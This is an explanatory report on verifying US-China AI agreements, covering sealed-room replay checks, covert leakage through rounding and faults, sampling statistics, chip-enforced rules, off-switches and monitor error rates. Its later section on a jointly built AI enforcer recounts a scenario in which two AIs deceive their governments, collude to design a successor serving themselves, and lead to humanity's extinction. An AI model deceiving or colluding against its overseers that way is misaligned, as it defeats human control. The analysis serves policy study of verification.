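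The result contains as little information as possible. If all is well, it may be just the hash that A asked about. If not, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

Cankaya recommends at least three machines in the room, with the third trusted by a third party. All of them must agree before anything leaves, so the third machine can block a result but can't outvote either rival.

Repeating the work of a large model takes powerful AI chips, and A may have none that it trusts. Cankaya proposes that A's small trusted machine send the question to an untrusted chip but withhold the answer that B recorded. Without that answer to copy, the untrusted chip can match B's record only by doing the computation. The trusted machine's hardest task is comparing the two results, so A's trusted computing base stays small even when the model is enormous.

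### What happens when the machines disagree

If B can't produce the data behind a hash, or produces data that don't match it, B has failed the challenge. A different answer from the repeated computation is harder to interpret, because B may have lied about the settings or the work, or some equipment may have failed. If the two machines give different verdicts, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

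Releasing nothing when the two machines disagree protects B, because A could otherwise program its machine to send out pieces of B's model disguised as verdicts. The investigation protects A, because without it B could suppress every true finding by programming its machine to disagree. B can still block a verdict under this rule, but it can't do so secretly.

That is a real improvement on a silent veto, but A learns only that the machines disagreed. Its own machine can't output the reason, since that might reveal B's secrets. Cankaya's draft doesn't specify what an investigation should involve, which Cankaya considers partly a political question.

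A can also learn something when no result leaves the room. Suppose A builds its machine to steal one secret bit of B's model by giving the correct verdict if the bit is 0 and a wrong one if it is 1. A wrong verdict doesn't match the verdict from B's machine, so no result comes out, and A can infer that the bit is 1.

A could do this again and again, blaming unreliable hardware each time. Cankaya therefore wants the two states to agree in advance on a fault budget, a rate above which they treat faults as suspicious. In setting the budget, they would have to allow for the information that even a rare fault can leak through its timing. If A's machine causes one fault in a day of 1,000 checks, the choice of which check fails can convey about ten bits. At ten bits a day, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than two billion years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take less than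 a month.

### Getting two honest machines to the same answer

A disagreement between the machines is only worth investigating if they rarely disagree when nobody has cheated. Rounding makes this difficult to achieve for AI computations. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101. An AI chip does a vast number of such sums, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. Running the same request again can therefore give a slightly different result.

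One response is to accept answers that nearly match, but this lets B hide messages in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, based on earlier research, that B could hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough for a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is by far the largest leak left in their design. Faking hardware failures would let B send only about one kilobit a day.

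Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of these differences are predictable. The experiments used ordinary software on Nvidia chips to run inference, in which a trained model answers requests. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave results that were identical to the last bit, without the special settings that slow the chips down. The exceptions came from certain routines for compressed models, in which parallel processes add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

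To make an answer repeatable, B has to record five things:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights of the AI model
- how B divided the work among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests in each batch.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so recording it adds one whole number to the log for each step. If the model picks its words partly at random, B must also record the seed of the random number generator.

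Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces every rounding step of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on the most complicated part of a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. This may be the most useful result for rival states, because a country could check the work of American chips on processors it made itself. The amount of hardware needed looks manageable. To check 3,200 requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, A would need about three current server processors for the arithmetic alone, and Cankaya expects the emulation to multiply that by at least ten.

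The emulator covers only Nvidia chips and doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type. Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kind of arithmetic, and several such models gave repeatable answers when run on the chips themselves.

Exact replay makes the fourth step of the check a plain pass or fail, but it also puts two of the design's requirements in tension. The machines in the room are supposed to share little code, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all, yet their results must match to the last bit. If both states installed Cankaya's emulator, their machines would reliably produce matching results, but any mistake in the emulator would affect both.

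### How much a random sample can show

Cankaya takes as an example a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Nobody can repeat them all, so A relies on random checks. Suppose a share p of the traffic violates the agreement, and A checks n requests. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the probability that A finds nothing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A wants the largest p that could plausibly have escaped notice. Setting this probability to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

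p ≈ 3/n.

After n clean checks, A can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/n of the traffic is in violation. For 300 checks the limit is 1 per cent, for 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent, and for 10,000 it is 0.03 per cent. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so a larger one doesn't need more checks. If B cheats on just 0.01 per cent of its traffic, 10,000 checks a day have a 63 per cent chance of catching it on the first day and a 95 per cent chance within three days.

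The rule holds only if A draws its checks at random from a complete record and B cannot predict them. Each check must also recognise any violation it covers. If the screening software recognises only half of the violations, the limit doubles to 6/n. If B says it has lost the requested data, the check must count as a failure, because otherwise B could hide violations by claiming to have lost the data that incriminate it.

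In Cankaya's example, even 0.03 per cent is about five million requests a day. The limit would seriously hinder a state that needs much of its computing power for a secret project, but not one that wants a model's help with a single cyberattack.

### Telling a violation from a malfunction

The 3/n rule applies only when A finds no failures, and a real system will produce some. A must then work out what caused each mismatch, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. The cause might be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or screening software that misjudged an unusual case. B can cheat safely if A excuses every mismatch as a malfunction, but treating every mismatch as a violation will soon destroy the agreement through false alarms. Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

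Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. The two states would also agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that reliably establishes whether an alarm came from error or malice. Nobody has written such a procedure for AI.

Exact replay should remove most of the ambiguity from the repeated computation, but not from the screening. No formula can determine whether a customer's purpose is forbidden, so Cankaya expects AI models to do much of the screening. A commenter on Cankaya's draft argued that the models' false alarms would give B a new strategy, which is to keep its cheating within the usual level of noise and let A get used to dismissing alarms.

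As a hypothetical example, suppose A makes 10,000 checks a day and the screening wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000, giving A about ten false alarms a day. If B cheats on 0.03 per cent of its traffic, A gets about 13 alarms, which is well within normal daily variation. But over 30 days, A would get about 390 alarms instead of 300, and chance alone would almost never produce such a large excess.

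A could therefore detect steady cheating without knowing which alarms were real. But it would need to know accurately how often false alarms occur when B is complying, and B could raise that rate by choosing customers or products that confuse the screening. A would also have only a statistic to offer as public evidence. This seems to be the weakest part of the design, and better hardware would not fix it.

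### Evidence that does not come from the cable

Two machines that receive the same data can protect the parties from each other's false reports, but both will miss whatever never crossed the cable. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for protection in different sources of evidence. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and arrived at six largely independent layers of verification:

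- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

They think any one of these could verify an agreement by itself if states implemented it fully. They focus on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months.

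Cankaya's design belongs mostly to the second layer, but each state relies on its own device rather than on the taps Baker and colleagues describe, which both states have vetted.

The taps and the sensors probably both need a secure cluster of computers to analyse what they collect, so a state that corrupted the cluster could defeat both layers. The three layers that rely on people don't have this weakness, and states could start using them with little preparation. But their effectiveness is hard to predict, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

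Zero-knowledge proofs would replace A's machine in the room. With such a proof, B can convince A that a certain model produced a certain output without revealing the model or the customer's data. A can check the proof at home, in seconds or less, with software its own engineers wrote. No machine belonging to A would have to handle B's secrets, so none could leak them through deliberate faults.

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes. Proving a single step of fine-tuning, a light form of training, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The technique is improving quickly. The fastest figure in their survey, from the company Attestable, is 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter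 model on one chip, although the systems differ too much for a direct comparison.

Random sampling makes even slow proofs useful. In Cankaya's example of 200,000 chips, 100 additional chips working only on proofs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day at the speed for a 13-billion-parameter model. If all the proofs passed, A could conclude that violations made up no more than 0.028 per cent of the traffic.

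Cankaya treats the proofs as a second choice for now. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions. A proof will therefore not match the recorded answer to the last bit unless it also reproduces the chip's rounding, which no proof has done yet.

### Hidden chips, training runs and cost

Readers of Cankaya's draft raised several objections besides the one about false alarms. The most basic is that the design covers only the data centres A knows about. One commenter pointed out that A would also need a trustworthy way to track chips, because otherwise B could build a secret data centre and do its banned work there. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important, but replied that it was outside the scope of the design and that its solutions were more political than technical. Baker and colleagues explicitly include the search for hidden data centres in verification. Much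 of that search would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Even if the machines in the sealed room work well, a limit on a whole country can't be reliable unless the list of its data centres is too.

Training is harder to check than inference. The chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data with one another, while little needs to enter or leave the building. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, judges that taps on this internal traffic would probably have to be introduced in phases. Training software also uses more of the operations that make results unrepeatable, though repeatable alternatives exist and some leading developers already prefer them. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a commenter doubted that A could check a few steps with little effort.

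Cankaya proposes starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. That order makes sense technically, but it is awkward for diplomats, who discuss caps on training runs more often than any other limit. The design could still help check compliance with a simpler rule, that a particular data centre does no training. If A can confirm that the chips spent nearly all their time answering customers, it can conclude that they had little time left for training.

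Another commenter expected exact replay to be prohibitively expensive. Developers would have to freeze all their software or test it again after every update, and honest users would bear the same costs as cheats, which would encourage everyone to move to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that inference is normally repeatable already, citing the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training.

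Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre itself. The target for the whole system is under 10 per cent of the data centre's cost, and ideally under 1 per cent. Nobody has published a full estimate that includes the guards, sealed rooms and shielding against radio signals, which could easily cost more than the taps.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a broader criticism of a plan for a US-Chinese slowdown that depends on similar methods. Friedman argues that such verification never removes the need for trust, because the parties still have to trust declarations of computing power, inspectors, rules of evidence and whoever settles disputes. This is also true of Cankaya's design, which starts from physical inspection, but the design does remove the need to trust a rival's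 chips. That would be valuable even if the other needs for trust remained, because earlier attempts at verification often failed at that point.

### What engineers have built so far

The parts of the design are at very different stages.

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Fibre splitters and joint coin flips | Established and in use elsewhere |
| Hashing of live traffic | Tested on a server at 400 gigabits a second, with mixed results |
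| Active warden | Built from a reprogrammed network switch, but not yet in fixed circuits |
| Exact replay of inference | Working for one small model on four kinds of Nvidia chip |
| Complete recording device | Design only |
| Sealed room with rival machines | Design only |
| Procedure for investigating disagreements | Not yet written |

Stock exchanges already use comparable taps to monitor people with a motive to hide things. Deutsche Börse, for example, records trading traffic in Frankfurt with 60 such devices. But a trader who wants to deceive a regulator has far fewer resources than a state.

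Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes the most direct test of a component. Engineers at the firm sent traffic at up to 400 gigabits a second into a server with 32 processor cores, which hashed the packets as they arrived. Two of the hashing methods kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but none kept up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. Small packets matter because a chatbot often sends its answer one token at a time, in messages of about 200 bytes. However, links at the edge of a data centre typically run at about 100 gigabits a second, which is much easier to keep up with.

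The two methods that kept up have another drawback for rivals. Both use a secret key and are designed to be secure against people who don't have it, but in Cankaya's design B must recompute every hash, so B would need the key too. A could perhaps reveal each key only after the hashes were safely recorded. BLAKE3, which needs no key, reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

Specialised circuits may solve both problems. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could run a standard keyless method at 400 gigabits a second using only 13 per cent of its circuits. Amodo Design plans to try this approach next.

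Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration of the recording device in a few months, using a single server in place of the data centre. They also want security specialists to attack the device, which no one can do properly until a complete one exists.

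## Designs in which rivals share the power to enforce

In Cankaya's design, the machines in the sealed room can only report. If they find a violation, the two governments still have to decide how to respond, and either can do nothing. Other designs settle the response in advance. One plan lets each state destroy the other's newer AI chips without anyone's permission. In another, the chips enforce rules that the states can change only if both sign the change. A more speculative idea is to hand enforcement to an AI that the rivals have jointly built or checked.

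### A plan in which each side can destroy the other's new chips

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small research group that writes detailed scenarios, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of what the group thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI research so that AI far beyond human ability arrives in about 2040 instead of within a few years. The group puts the chance of anything like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

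Under the deal, both countries declare their large data centres, open them to inspection and publish what happens in the ones that do AI research. Research slows, but the number of chips keeps growing. If the deal collapsed after several years, both countries would resume racing with far more computing power than they started with. The plan therefore gives each country the means to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

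Kokotajlo recommends combining two ways for the United States and China to share the power to enforce an agreement. American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States, so either country could shut down the other's new chips by withholding the code. As a cruder backup in case someone finds a way around the codes, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could send troops to seize the other's data centres, though the staff would presumably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure is less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

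This is a 1-of-2 rule for penalties, the opposite of a unanimity rule, except that the accuser expects to lose its own new data centres in return. China, for example, can destroy American chips without anyone else's agreement. Kokotajlo wants the expected loss to be large enough that neither country would accept it over a tariff, but small enough that either would accept it to stop something it feared more.

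The host countries would also gain power, because they could destroy the data centres on their soil. Kokotajlo thinks this concession would help win them over. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes a reader who could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada. In response, Kokotajlo proposes choosing a country that wants them.

### Disputes too small for destruction

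Most disputes would not justify wrecking two economies. In the plan's example, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning after its release and would be worth a great deal of money. But the safety checks of the time rely on testing a model before release, and a model that kept learning could pick up abilities that nobody had tested. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, and American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

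*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, objects that it leaves the two countries to argue over what to forbid, with almost no procedure for deciding. The plan does explain at length how each country can see what the other is doing and destroy the other's chips. In the story, a practice is banned when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

International agreements usually limit how far brute force can settle a dispute, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was meant to do. The essay argues that before signing, a government would want to know what happens between the first complaint and the loss of much of its economy. The essay does not treat the lack of such a procedure as an oversight, since one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

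One of the plan's authors replied below the essay that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author added that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would greatly improve on the present. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that countries would handle lesser disputes with ordinary pressure, such as tariffs or export controls, and that a project would be less likely to go ahead the more it frightened the other powers.

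That is a fair reason to prefer the plan to no deal, but it doesn't show that the two countries would sign. The critic argued in a rejoinder that a state that signed would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite danger from its rival, which could now cripple its economy for reasons unrelated to AI. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, for example, it might gain by destroying both countries' chips. The critic added that a dangerous AI project couldn't be detected the way radar detects a missile launch, and would have to be identified by a panel of experts who were likely to disagree.

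### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether a government would act even after a clear breach. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching a nuclear attack would, under Plan A, stop them from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could leave both countries' data centres intact and join the race.

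Destruction might also leave China further behind. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20 per cent. Each also stores chips beyond the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal, so the United States has 80 per cent of the stored chips and China has 8 per cent. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth of America's.

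A slow decision would be almost as bad as none. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make runaway AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, about five times as fast. Computing power in the story grows about 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040, which would make the research 25 times as fast (5²) in 2033 and about 600 times as fast (5⁴) in 2040. A year's progress at the original speed would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. Forethought thinks that by then this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

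A third AI power, such as Europe, would complicate matters further. It would presumably have to put some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach, so neither country could stop it alone.

Kokotajlo accepts that a country might back down from enforcing the agreement. For example, a future American government might go ahead with building superintelligence because it believed it could do so safely, while other countries were unsure. Kokotajlo argues that those countries would hold back only if the danger seemed modest, and that by then the world would have gained several years of safety research. But a government might also hold back because its voters could not bear the loss, or because it had misjudged the danger. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is misjudgement by regulators.

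Forethought leans towards a different deal, which would freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. If that deal broke down, the effects would be less sudden, because building data centres takes time. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Forethought also suggests keeping the original plan but removing the hesitation by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This threat would be more credible, but a false alarm could destroy most of both countries' economies, and both would have to trust the AI that raised it.

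### Rules that the chips enforce

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an earlier design centred on a formal procedure for deciding what to forbid. The design starts from an AI chip with a second, smaller processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This guarantee processor can observe what the AI chip computes, prove facts about that computation to outsiders and, if the parties want, block forbidden work.

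Two states could use guarantee processors only for verification. Each would prove that it was keeping the agreement, and a state that discovered a breach would respond itself, probably by dropping its own restraint as well. Or the states could load rules that the chips enforce themselves, such as blocking any training run above a certain size unless the model has passed agreed safety tests. A government that regretted such an agreement would have to make new chips without guarantee processors to escape the rules, which would give the other states time to react.

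Since the rules bind everyone, the most important question is who can change them. Aarne and Petrie propose a basic scheme:

1. A few major states or groups of states act as approvers. The factory puts their public keys into every guarantee processor, and a new set of rules takes effect only if all of them have signed it.
2. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months. A chip that has not received a newer set by then locks down.
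3. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

The unanimity rule in the first step protects each approver from rules that the others might write against it, such as one that slows down only the kind of chip it uses. The drawback is that the approver least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can become. Expiry makes sure that everyone installs the latest rules. The third step is there to stop any approver from exploiting expiry by refusing to sign until the others meet its demands.

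With three approvers, two can keep the chips running, but with only the United States and China, a majority means both of them, and the ransom problem comes back. If one signature is enough for an extension, China could sign stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and cannot sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to later research.

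A vote among many states would avoid the veto, but the major powers would be unlikely to accept it. If a change required seven votes out of ten, a state would need four votes to block it, and each major power would probably demand that many. A baseline is a more promising way to soften a deadlock. A chip whose rules had expired would still perform small computations and work that the approvers had already cleared. If hospitals and banks could keep running their existing models, a missing signature would be much less of a threat. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions.

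The rules may be even harder to write. A chip would need a program that could recognise a dangerous computation from technical facts alone, but the danger often depends on how someone uses the result. Aarne and Petrie expect a workable agreement to combine a few firm prohibitions with verification of everything else.

### Why automatic rules may be less stable

Chips that enforce the rules seem safer than chips that only report, but Aarne and Petrie reach the opposite conclusion with a simple model of two rivals. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each state, and let winning an AI race be worth W. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both states, which happens with probability d if they race. Finally, let q be the chance that the first state to cheat wins the race, if there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

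W × (1 − d) × q < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, this gives q < 0.74, so a state would need to expect roughly a three-in-four chance of winning before cheating was worthwhile. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 0.56, just over an even chance. The numbers are guesses about how governments think, so the model can't show that a real agreement would last. It is more useful for comparing agreements, because the better agreement, other things being equal, gives a cheat a smaller head start.

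When chips only report, a state that discovers cheating can start racing at once, so q stays close to one half. When chips enforce the rules, the honest state's own chips still restrict it. Suppose one state found a software flaw that unlocked millions of its chips. Only that state would be free of the limits, and as an approver it could refuse to sign any change that would release the others. Aarne and Petrie therefore judge that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable, if it addresses the danger at all. But such an agreement can collapse very suddenly, since every state still has unrestricted chips.

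If the rivals can't agree on one design for the guarantee processor, Aarne and Petrie would put two in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device when their outputs differ. A mismatch would then stop the chip, whereas in Cankaya's sealed room it only holds back a report, so each bloc could disable the other's computing by making its own processor produce wrong outputs. Both processors would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps several nested enclosures from different makers.

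### An off-switch spread through the chip

Both Plan A's codes and chip-enforced rules depend on hardware that a determined owner can't bypass. A single security processor is an obvious target, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny security blocks through the chip. Each block controls something small but essential, such as whether data goes left or right at a junction. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

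Each block works as a dead man's switch, which stops the machine unless someone keeps giving permission. An ordinary "off" signal would not work, because the owner could shield the chip from it.

1. The block generates a random number of 128 bits, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a private key. The signed number is a licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its wiring, and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
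4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops the function it controls.

The owner can't reuse an old licence, because the block requires a new number each time. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

Whose signature the blocks require determines whether the switch suits an agreement that one state can end or one that needs consensus. In Plan A, an American chip would need China's signature, so China could stop it alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states might be enough, in which case the chip would stop only if all of them refused. Petrie doesn't say who should hold the keys and leaves approval by several parties to future work.

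The design is better suited to stopping smugglers than rival states. Petrie mainly assumes that the attacker is a secret private project with a budget of about a billion dollars, and treats a state attacker as a more ambitious case. A state may also have designed the chip. If an American firm weakened the random number generators, as Becker and colleagues did, the numbers might repeat, and old Chinese licences would then work again. Petrie would have some blocks count licences instead of generating random numbers, and would have auditors take sample chips apart, though nobody could prove that the unopened chips were the same.

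Timing is another problem. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop legitimate work. On Forethought's figures for 2040, runaway research could finish before the last licence ran out. Designing new chips also takes years, and replacing old ones takes longer, so the switch wouldn't affect chips that already exist when a deal begins.

### An AI that enforces the agreement

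Forethought suggested letting machines carry out the threat. A more radical possibility is to make the enforcer an AI that serves the agreement instead of either state. The idea grew out of a question about how AI systems might cooperate. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with each other's secrets. A merger removes some of these problems, but adds the problem of making managers serve the owners. Dai thought that AIs might find merging much more attractive, and by merging meant something like creating a third AI to act for both.

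One way to merge is joint construction, in which the two AIs, or the states behind them, agree on a design that gives weight to the goals of each. They build the new system in a place both can watch, then transfer their resources to it in stages. Neither has to prove what is inside its old system, because both inspect the new one.

Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argued that AIs able to merge their goals in this way would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The argument is easiest to follow for a machine with an explicit utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes, because two formulas can be averaged. Today's AI systems have no such explicit formula, so their builders would have to train the compromise into the new system. Both states would then face the problem of finding any backdoor in the trained model.

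Dai also noticed a conflict with human control. If people can shut down an AI or change how it works, it can't easily merge with one that nobody can change, or that answers to different people. If either of two states can switch off their joint enforcer, each has its veto back, but if neither can, nobody can correct the enforcer when it is wrong. Requiring both to agree on a shutdown would help only if the mistake hurt both.

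*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI with human-level general abilities would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Digital copies can preserve the instructions exactly, and the AI staff would not age or die. If most of the world's economic and military powers created such an institution to enforce a treaty and gave it the means to defend itself, a later government could not simply withdraw, as governments have done from past treaties. The institution would enforce a badly drafted treaty for just as long as a good one. The paper's claim is about technical feasibility. It depends on AI systems that faithfully pursue the goals their builders choose, and it gives two builders who distrust each other no way to test whether their system does.

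Plan A ends with a version of this. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes a handover in about 2040, once people are very certain that AI systems share human aims. Politicians would continue to make policy, but AIs would have the final say over things like nuclear weapons. If a leader ordered a launch for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would not obey. That level of certainty would be hard to reach, and the plan allows the world to wait as long as it takes.

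The same group had already imagined how a jointly built enforcer could go wrong. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, the leading American and Chinese AIs propose a treaty and design a shared successor, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Diplomats from both countries watch as it is installed on tamper-evident hardware. But the two AIs are no longer loyal to their governments and have designed Consensus-1 to serve themselves, and humanity eventually dies out.

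A story is not evidence that this would happen, but it identifies an assumption that no hardware inspection can test, which is that each side's AI is really working for that side. If both governments rely on their own AIs to check the shared one, and both AIs are deceiving them, the two checks will give the same wrong answer.

| | Mutually assured compute destruction | Rules enforced by chips | Jointly built AI enforcer |
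|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Either state alone, at the likely cost of its own new data centres | The chips, under rules that every approver has signed | The AI, within the terms its builders gave it |
| Who can block | Nobody, unless the target has disabled its switches or can defend its data centres | Any approver can block new rules, but not the enforcement of current ones | Either state before the handover, and perhaps nobody after it |
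| What happens on disagreement | Bargaining and threats, with destruction as the last resort | Enough approvers extend the old rules, or the chips lock down or fall back to a baseline | The AI decides, unless the states have kept a way to stop it |
| Main thing left unproved | That a government would carry out the threat in time | That rivals can trust the processor, and that a chip can recognise dangerous work | That both states can verify what the AI will do |

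## How requiring agreement changes the rate of errors

In Cankaya's sealed room, every machine must agree before a report leaves, while Plan A lets one state act alone. Requiring more agreement reduces false alarms (reports of violations that didn't happen) but increases misses (violations that go unreported). The size of both effects depends on whether the systems err on the same cases.

### When the errors are independent

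Suppose states A and B each have a monitoring system that checks B's training runs for violations. Each system raises a false alarm on an honest run with probability a = 2 per cent and misses a violation with probability m = 10 per cent. Suppose the errors are independent, so that a mistake by one system does not change the probability that the other will make one.

Under a unanimity rule, a false alarm requires both systems to be wrong about the same honest run, which happens with probability a² = 0.04 per cent. But both must also catch a violation for the pair to act on it, which happens with probability (1 − m)² = 81 per cent, so the pair misses 19 per cent of violations. If either system may act alone, false alarms rise to 1 − (1 − a)² = 3.96 per cent and misses fall to m² = 1 per cent.

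Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, gives the formula for any k-of-n rule. If each of n independent systems raises an alarm with probability p, the probability that at least k of them do is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i systems out of n. Setting p = a gives the false alarms, and setting p = 1 − m gives the share of violations caught. For a 2-of-3 rule, false alarms come to 3a²(1 − a) + a³, or about 0.12 per cent, and misses to about 2.8 per cent.

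The table also shows what each rule would do with 10,000 runs, of which 100 are violations.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Honest runs accused | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 2% | 10% | 198 | 90 |
| Either of two | 3.96% | 1% | 392 | 99 |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 19% | 4 | 81 |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 2.8% | 12 | 97 |
| All of three | 0.0008% | 27.1% | 0 | 73 |

With one system, less than a third of accusations are true, because honest runs are much more common than violations. When two systems must agree before an accusation is made, about 95 per cent are true. This is the best statistical argument for a unanimity rule, and it gets stronger as violations become rarer.

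Whether the extra misses are worth accepting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed the same trade-off for committees that approve projects. The more harm a wrong approval does compared with a wrong refusal, the more votes the committee should require. In the example, requiring both systems to flag a run, instead of one, spares 194 honest runs from false alarms and misses nine more violations. That is worthwhile unless a miss does more than about 22 times as much harm as a false alarm. Replacing agreement by two of three systems with agreement by both of two is much harder to justify, since it spares only about eight honest runs and misses 16 more violations.

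The two states will probably disagree about how bad each kind of error is. When B is the accused, a false alarm harms B and a miss harms A, so B will want a stricter rule for declaring a violation than A does.

### When the errors overlap

Two systems rarely err independently. Their engineers may have read the same textbooks, or the programs may use the same faulty data. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, reports 429 inputs on which at least two AI-written programs failed. About 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

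Suppose each system errs with probability p. If the errors are independent, both err with probability p². If they always err together, both err with probability p, which is higher by p − p² = p(1 − p). The correlation ρ measures how much of that difference is actually present, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones:

P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

At ρ = 0.3, the probability that both systems falsely accuse the same honest run is 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.0196, or about 0.63 per cent. That is roughly 16 times the 0.04 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

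The same correlation reduces misses under a unanimity rule, where a violation escapes if either system misses it. Each system misses 10 per cent of violations. Both miss the same violation with probability 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. Violations missed by both count only once, so the total missed is 10 + 10 − 3.7 = 16.3 per cent, down from 19 per cent.

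This is because correlation makes two systems behave more like one. At ρ = 0.3, adding the second system changes both error rates by only 70 per cent as much as adding an independent one would. False alarms fall by 1.4 percentage points instead of almost 2, and misses rise by 6.3 points instead of 9. At ρ = 1, the second system has no effect, so the false alarm rate is again 2 per cent and the miss rate 10 per cent.

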